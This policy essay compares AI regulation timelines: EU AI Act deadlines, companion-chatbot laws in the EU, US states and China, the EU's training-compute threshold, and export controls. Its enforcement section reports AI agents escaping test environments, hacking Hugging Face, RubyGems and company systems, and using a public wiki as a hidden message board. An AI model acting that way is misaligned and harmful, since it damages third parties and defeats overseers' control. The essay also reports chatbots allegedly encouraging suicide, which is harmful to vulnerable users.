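To compare this with the pace of AI over the whole period, the table uses a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's score is the length of task it completes about half the time. METR found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table applies that rate throughout, so the figure for 2027 is a projection.

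| Date | Event | Months since proposal | Doublings at METR's long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 | 3 |
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards | 25 | 4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 32 | 5 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 6 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | 55 | 8 |
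| August 2026 | First date for Annex III duties | 63 | 9 |
| December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfake systems applies | 67 | 10 |
| December 2027 | New date for Annex III duties | 79 | 11 |

Eleven doublings mean tasks about two thousand times as long. The true number of doublings is probably higher, because METR also saw signs of a faster pace from 2024, with a doubling about every four months. If that pace lasted until December 2027, there would be around 16 doublings in total. At the slower rate, task length would double more than twice during the Omnibus's 16-month delay, roughly a fivefold increase.

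These METR figures mostly cover software work, which is only loosely related to ranking job applicants and hardly related to editing photographs. A use also stays in its category when models get better at it. The sexual deepfake problem arose less from a sudden advance in capability than from a company making a known capability available to millions of people.

The standards are more likely to become outdated than the list of high-risk uses. The Commission requested them in May 2023, when a typical hiring tool only scored applications. By December 2027, after between seven and eight further doublings at the slower rate, employers may be handing the whole search to an agent that runs for days. Counting errors on a fixed set of CVs would miss much of what such an agent does, including how it selects people to contact. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in its codes for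 the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

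## Companion chatbots: a use missing from the lists

Even after the Omnibus, Annex III does not list companionship as a use. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging conversation. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples, but general assistants can also be used this way. A fifteen-year-old might ask ChatGPT for help with chemistry homework and, an hour later, tell it about falling out with her best friend.

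### What changed in the models

People confided in computers long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of what people typed and turned them into questions. Some users became attached to it, but its replies became unconvincing as soon as the conversation went beyond its script.

A modern language model doesn't follow a script. It learned from enormous amounts of text, so it can respond sensibly to almost anything. It can also take in much more of a conversation at once, so what the girl typed at the start still shapes the replies an hour later. Many products save details from earlier chats and use them in new ones. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that a companion that remembers yesterday's argument can seem like someone who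 knows the user.

Developers train models using people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Roeingh notes that consistently agreeable, sympathetic answers can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one.

Companionship is therefore partly a by-product of making a good assistant, and no provider has to list it as an intended purpose. The drafters of Annex III could have known about companion apps, since Replika came out in 2017, but in 2021 they would have found it much harder to foresee that homework helpers would become companions too.

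### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many people use companion chatbots depend heavily on what a survey counts. Vian Bakir and a colleague screened 1,279 British teenagers in 2025 and found that about 79% had used an AI companion, according to their article in Tech Policy Press. This figure doesn't show how many rely on one, which is very different from having used one. The researchers think chatbots matter more as confidants than as lovers, though the latter role gets most of the attention.

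A YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds in June 2026 asked directly about confiding in AI. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, whereas parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI at all, 14% confided in it, or at least one in twenty of all French 11- and 12-year-olds.

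Confiding is a small part of what people do with general assistants. In OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT messages, 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Later that year, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was still over a million people.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

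The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the trial in 2025. They studied 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the users with depression, much more than among people on the waiting list. However, the team had trained Therabot on conversations written for therapy and checked its messages for safety, so an ordinary assistant might do much worse.

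The evidence for companion apps is weaker. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. That would be an important benefit, but the survey had no comparison group, and students who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it.

In a four-week experiment published in 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, so it is hard to treat emotional conversation alone as the problem.

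All three studies involved adults, although most of the new laws are meant to protect children. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek reviews the wider evidence and finds that benefits and harms depend heavily on how companies design their products. Goutbeek worries that advertising, which OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce on ChatGPT, will reward designs that keep people talking.

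The worst alleged harms are deaths, and most of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuits. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself on 28 February 2024 after forming an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued that October. Character.AI and Google settled this case and several others in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech, so no trial determined whether the chatbot had caused his death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, which OpenAI denies. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

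These cases are a good reason to look for dangerous designs, but they can't show how common the harm is. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be suicidal whatever chatbots do. Nobody knows how many of them called a helpline because of a chatbot.

### The EU: monitoring, then a separate proposal

One government and many respondents to the consultation raised companion or self-help chatbots during the first annual review of the EU's lists. The European Commission found that most self-help chatbots matched no use case in Annex III, pointed to other rules that might apply, and decided to collect more evidence. Each of those rules covers only part of the problem:

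- The Commission thinks the most harmful chatbots may fall under the bans on manipulative and exploitative AI. But a regulator would have to link the chatbot's techniques to significant harm, which is difficult if the harm builds up over months of friendly conversation.
- Medical device law applies if a company markets its chatbot for a specific mental health condition or for guiding people through treatment. A company that sells "wellbeing" can often avoid it.
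- Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. The fifteen-year-old already knows this.
- Emotion recognition is on the high-risk list, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data. A chatbot that detects sadness in the girl's voice may be high-risk, while one that detects it in her typed words is not.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). That seems fair for companion chatbots, at least until a regulator tests the Act's bans. The gap is also harder to close than the one for tenant screening, because companionship fits none of Annex III's areas well and the Commission would probably need a new law.

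The European Commission issued its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026, four months after the review. It mainly concerns social media, and would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves. Article 14, Roeingh explains, covers chatbots and would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. By default, they could not reuse what a child had told the chatbot in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

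The proposal still needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council. Parliament has already called for a stricter approach, with a default age limit of 16 for companions that pose risks to minors, according to its summary of the resolution. The KIDS Act would not add companions to the high-risk list or protect lonely adults. The AI Act's Advisory Forum has not changed the list either. Uuk reports that small groups at its November meeting discussed companions or agents as possible topics for future advice.

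### California: a definition based on capability

California took a different approach in Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Since 1 January 2026 an operator has had to:

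- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

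The definition probably covers a general assistant. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but the fifteen-year-old's second conversation served none of these purposes. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless expects uncertainty about general-purpose products, partly because people may disagree about what counts as a sustained relationship.

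Defining a category by capability made the Czech presidency's 2022 Council text far too broad. The same approach works better in California because the duties are light. A company that makes an assistant can run a suicide-prevention protocol without testing the product for every conceivable use, so covering too many products does little harm.

California added stricter rules in September 2026. According to Levy, developers must assess the risks to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks and submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

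### New York: from notices to banned features

New York became the first state to regulate these products when its first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Like SB 243, the law requires notices that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but only the attorney general can enforce it. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The maker of a general assistant could argue that it designed the product to answer questions and that any relationship was incidental.

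The second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, largely removes that argument. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation with "ongoing, adaptive responses". The main exemptions are for customer service and for efficiency, research or technical help, and they apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else. A general assistant can discuss other things, so it is probably covered, although no court or regulator has confirmed this.

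The bill bars operators from offering minors any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Few people would defend some of these, such as promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy, but others are ordinary chatbot traits, such as flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the system has emotions. To offer these features to adults, an operator must check every user's age. Otherwise, it must give adults the same version as children. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny also found a news report giving 1 June.

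The law lets the attorney general add more features by regulation, so New York can respond to a new design without passing another statute. The European Commission probably can't do the same for companion chatbots.

### China: a narrower category

China's internet regulator and four other authorities adopted rules on human-like interactive AI on 10 April 2026, less than three months after their consultation closed, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains that Chinese officials cite users' emotional dependence among their concerns.

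Companies must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities before they launch such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. This is a sensible use of a numerical threshold, because a bad design could hurt more people when a service has more users.

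The final rules are narrower than the December 2025 draft. They apply to services that provide sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. It is unclear whether they cover the fifteen-year-old's assistant, because the teenager uses it as a productivity tool and then, an hour later, as a confidant.

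### How long each response took

The table counts full months from the Florida boy's death in February 2024. The count could start earlier, because a Belgian man killed himself in 2023 after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but there is much more public evidence about the Florida case. Using one start date for every government ignores what happened in each country, but it shows how quickly each acted on a problem that all of them could read about.

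| Rule | Binding from | Months since the death | Does it cover a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | 20 | Arguable, since it depends on design |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | 22 | Probably |
| China, interim measures | July 2026 | 28 | Unclear if it is sold as a productivity tool |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | 34 | Probably |
| EU, KIDS Act | Still a proposal | 33 so far | Yes, if minors can use it |

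Governments can hardly be blamed for the months before the mother's lawsuit, because few people knew about the case. Counted from the lawsuit in October 2024, New York's first law took about a year. American states and China wrote separate rules for companions and did not have to fit them into an existing list of high-risk uses. The EU's existing bans and data protection law applied throughout its 33 months, so users had some protection.

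### Fast laws or better evidence?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns of a moral panic. Nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting duties and still not protect children. Many copy age checks and bans from social media laws that Ambrose considers ineffective. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

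New York's second law illustrates the danger. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the remark may count as encouragement or as illegal flattery. The law also restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions, so a chatbot may be unable to warn a child about a peanut allergy the child mentioned the day before. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, fears that companies will restrict tutoring and homework tools.

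The memory rule could also be dangerous for a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. The EU's proposal handles this case better because it has a safety exception. Dickinson's warning that hurried statutes lock in early designs seems to apply, since removing New York's memory rule would presumably require another statute.

But the case for waiting for more evidence is weak when a duty imposes little burden and the possible harm is irreversible. Referring a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, for example, doesn't require a large trial to justify it. Governments that only wait may also never get the evidence, since the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover most companion chatbots.

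California will start collecting some evidence in July 2027, when operators must begin reporting annually how often they refer users to crisis services. These counts won't show whether the referrals helped or whether the conversations harmed anyone. A legislature could require more, such as data access for independent researchers, and set a date for deciding which duties to keep. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the effects of chatbot laws after enactment.

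Lawmakers should probably require crisis protocols and basic disclosures quickly, but ask for stronger evidence before banning ordinary features such as memory. By that standard, SB 243 was justified when it passed, and so are the self-harm and secrecy provisions of New York's second law. That law's limits on memory and praise needed more testing first, or at least an expiry date.

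## The EU's computing-power threshold for the most capable models

The AI Act uses its second classification, which lawmakers added in 2023, to decide which general-purpose models need the closest supervision. This classification depends on how capable a model is, not on Annex III. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

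The threshold of 10^25 operations is roughly what 10,000 of the best AI chips of 2023 could do in a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. When negotiators chose the threshold that December, only a handful of known models were above it.

### How a model enters the upper tier

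The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, gives two routes into the tier. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 mentions benchmarks as a way to judge this but sets no scores, so in practice the judgment rests mainly on the computing threshold. The second route is a decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

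A company that trains a chat model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, according to the consultancy EY (2025). The argument must be about what the model can do, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models by Technology's Legal Edge (2025). If the company does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model, it can designate the model anyway.

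A model below the line can enter the tier only if the Commission takes the trouble to assess it. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the model's size, meaning its number of parameters, its training data and the computation used (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*);
- the kinds of input and output it handles, with biological sequences as one example;
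- its benchmark results, its autonomy, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Having 10,000 business users counts towards a model's designation but does not by itself put the model in the upper tier, as it would have under Spain's 2023 draft.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, with the same three to six months of scrutiny as for a new Annex III entry. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026, after the Omnibus, and there is no sign that the Commission has designated any model below it.

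### How many models are above it

Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI named 33 models that were probably above the threshold, in a list that ends around mid-2025, and found another 22 that it could not rule out. Many of the estimates are based on benchmark scores and are wrong by a factor of about two on average. An error of that size could put a model like the first Mistral Large, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, on the wrong side of the threshold.

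The number of models above the EU's threshold must be considerably higher now. The middle projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 notable models above 10^26, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

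### Why a fixed line ages

Wang and colleagues object to such thresholds because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model as capable as one at the 10^25 FLOP threshold needs only 10^25 / *g*^*t* FLOP. With *g* = 3, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

The best-known estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results from language models. They found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. Longterm Wiki credits Epoch AI with a similar estimate, that efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, which puts *g* between 2 and 4. Ho's data ended in 2023 and measured how well models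 predict text, which is only a rough guide to how well they hack or do research. A value of 3 for 2026 is therefore only a reasonable guess.

| Years after December 2023 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 9.8 × 10^21 |

The threshold is now three years old. At the middle rate, matching a model that was at the threshold in 2023 takes a month on about 370 chips instead of 10,000. Far more companies can afford that, and the presumption doesn't apply to models trained with so little computing power.

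This suggests lowering the threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that only equals GPT-4 is now far behind them. By that definition, the threshold should rise. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. In 2023 the threshold was about half of GPT-4's training computation, whereas xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 46 times the threshold. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Algorithmic improvements seem to justify lowering it, and more efficient hardware seems to justify raising it.

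Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on which risks it wants to address. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's booking system doesn't become harmless when a rival company releases a better one, although the hospital's security staff may by then have the better model. For that kind of risk, the threshold should fall. Risks from abilities nobody has seen before are mostly found in the newest and largest models, so a higher threshold would be enough.

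Lowering the threshold quickly becomes impractical, though. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025. A threshold that followed the middle column of the table would soon put hundreds of models in a tier meant for a few, and most of them would pose no threat. Computing power can identify the most advanced models fairly well, but it can't track a fixed level of danger for long.

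A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run, would avoid constant revision. In Epoch AI's middle projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed that threshold, while more than 200 models would have passed 10^26 by then. But a company would need to know how much computation its competitors used, and it could leave the tier just because a competitor trained a bigger model.

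### What training compute leaves out

Efficiency gains are gradual, so the Commission could at least plan for them. Other developments weaken the link between training computation and capability in ways that are harder to correct with a new threshold.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns much of what the large one can do, at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold, though the full-size o3 was above it. The guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. The computation used to generate training examples also counts toward the total. But a company that distils a competitor's model doesn't have to include the computation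 the competitor used to train it.

Retraining someone else's model also takes little computation. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less.

Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems with more time. The threshold does not reflect this because it counts only computation before release. A model that is mediocre when it answers at once can therefore be very good when a customer pays for an hour of reasoning. For this reason, Epoch AI had to stop using reasoning models' benchmark scores to estimate their training computation.

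Tools have a similar effect. A model that can only write text might describe how to attack a network, while the same model with a command line and internet access can try it. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model. That is sensible, but the Commission first has to become aware of the model.

### ESM3, a model outside both classifications

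Specialised models are a harder problem because the Act may not treat them as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A biologist gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, part of its shape or some keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. This lets a laboratory try thousands of variants on a computer before making any of them. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through its own service, which has safety filters.

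The upper tier is a subset of general-purpose models, so ESM3 can fall into it only if it counts as general-purpose. The Act is ambiguous on this. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count. Another gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what such models generate. Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 does not qualify. Their two indications are training computation above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to simulate physical systems, which is fairly close to what ESM3 does.

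Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version passes the computing test, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. The paper gives 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units, which works out to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure most likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download fails both tests, and dropping the language requirement would not make it qualify.

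How much this matters depends on whether ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to an attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and experimentally untested, and that they group the practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, into a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. Their case that the Act leaves out ESM3 is stronger than their case that the model is dangerous.

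Still, the omission is odd. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, so legislators evidently thought about such models, and the Act's recitals give easier weapons development as an example of systemic risk. Annex III doesn't list protein design either, so a much more dangerous successor to ESM3 could fall outside both of the Act's stricter tiers.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 directly, which they consider the easiest step for now. It could also rewrite its guidelines without anyone else's consent. Parliament and the Council could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to pose systemic risk. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses, though these would do little against an attacker inside Europe.

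Rewriting the Commission's guidelines looks like the best first step, because a company could challenge a designation that contradicts them. The new wording would have to cover models that do many tasks within biology without including every weather model. No remedy would do much about the free version of ESM3, because people who have downloaded it can keep it.

### The case for a first filter

Despite these gaps, the threshold has a practical advantage that no other test shares. Before training begins, a company can work out how much computing power it will use from the number of chips it has booked and for how long. It can therefore plan its safety testing in advance, and a small firm can quickly see that it is far below the threshold. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, and according to Mishcon de Reya's text of Recital 111, people may understand them better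 only after release.

Checking a model against the threshold is also easier than seriously testing whether it can design a pathogen, and the threshold still identifies most of the most capable models. Existing capabilities take less computation to reproduce over time, but companies mostly use the savings to improve their best models, so the most advanced general models are still among those that took the most computation. The threshold was meant only as a first filter. Companies can rebut the presumption for harmless models above it, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below it. Designation is the weak part of this design. It is acceptable for the filter to miss some models if somebody regularly checks the ones it missed, but the Commission does not seem to have used its designation power so far.

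The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. A threshold based on hacking skill would cover a small distilled model that has the skill and exclude a huge one that lacks it. But test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, including which tools they allow and how long they let the model reason. A company that would owe extra duties above a certain score has a reason not to try very hard. Someone also still has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test.

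The two methods work better together. The law could use computing power to determine who has to run the tests, then set their duties based on the results. The Commission could partly do this without a new law, because Article 51 lets it add benchmarks by delegated act.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should instead apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, whatever their individual models look like. A company's spending appears in its accounts and changes slowly. Distilling a model or letting it reason for longer would not change the company's duties. Those duties could also cover models the company uses internally and never sells.

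Developer-based rules that use a spending threshold can miss dangers created by small teams. A small team that retrains a downloaded model, or builds a successor to ESM3, could stay well below any sensible threshold. These rules are best suited to risks that depend on how a large laboratory is run, such as poor security or careless testing.

California combines the two approaches. A year after vetoing SB 1047, its governor signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties fall only on developers of such models that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must:

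- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size.

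The revenue test spares a university or a start-up that trains one very large model. It also gives a well-funded newcomer with hardly any customers lighter duties than an established company with a similar model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would avoid this, because a newcomer may have no revenue but can't train a frontier model without spending a lot.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Only the legislature can then change them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but the Act sets no date by which the Commission must review it. A yearly review deadline for an authority that can also make the change would be better than either arrangement. American officials had to revise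 a similar threshold for computer exports repeatedly.

### The first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The fines also apply to companies that give false or incomplete information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office, which enforces the duties, had 140 staff in June, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

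In late July, OpenAI revealed that one of its AI agents had carried out an attack. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July (Foo, 2026). OpenAI's agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data (Constantin, 2026).

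The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of these requests had little to do with the upper tier. The Commission asked the 30 or so companies about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models about security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out companies it was already in close contact with.

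In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Act requires companies with models in the upper tier to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the Graz incident, but its spokesman would not say when. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen).

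By October the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic too. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and then contributed further questions, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered any changes by early December.

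The threshold has caused no trouble here. Both companies' leading models have been above it for years, and neither company seems to have disputed that its models belong in the upper tier. This is fairly good evidence that the threshold works as a first filter, although the case is an easy one. The Commission will find it harder to check a company that reports a figure just below 10^25. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

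The dispute is about whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act, Constantin reports. The Act does exempt research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That argument looks weak if a company was testing a version it already sold, but it is stronger for an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators meant planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for an agent to break into another company's servers.

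The Commission could answer that the duty to reduce systemic risks includes keeping models contained during development, since a provider that can't contain its next model probably has a problem with its current ones. That seems reasonable, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the court sided with the companies, the Commission could not fix the problem by itself, because a delegated act can move the threshold but not narrow the exemption for research. SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires the largest developers to assess the risks of internal use.

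## Computer export controls: a threshold revised again and again

The European Commission has not yet changed its computing threshold for AI models. The United States raised an older threshold for computer exports eight times between 1994 and 2006. That threshold set the speed of the fastest computer that American companies could sell to countries such as China and Russia without a government licence.

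Weather forecasters and designers of warheads, submarines and aircraft all need fast computers. The US government wanted American companies to sell as many as possible without helping rival weapons programmes. Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeatedly examined the export limits. How much a computer helped a weapons programme depended on what the buyer already knew. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cites a Department of Energy study that found that a country building its first simple nuclear bomb could manage with personal computers, and that China stood to gain the most from faster machines, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

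### How the limits worked

From 1991 the Commerce Department used a rating in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Manufacturers calculated it from a computer's design, mainly the clock speed of its processors, so it did not show how fast the machine ran a real program. From January 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer's country:

- Tier 1 (28 countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe): no licence at any speed.
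- Tier 2 (106 countries, including South Korea): a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 (50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel): a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes, and above 7,000 for everyone else.
- Tier 4 (seven countries, including Iran and North Korea): almost no sales.

In 1996, an American company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese weather office without a licence, but would have needed one to sell the same machine to a Chinese weapons laboratory. Five years later, the weather office might have had desktop computers that fast. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress, puts most new desktop computers of 2001 at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS.

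### Eight increases in twelve years

The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. Most of the figures are from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two limits are older than the tiers.

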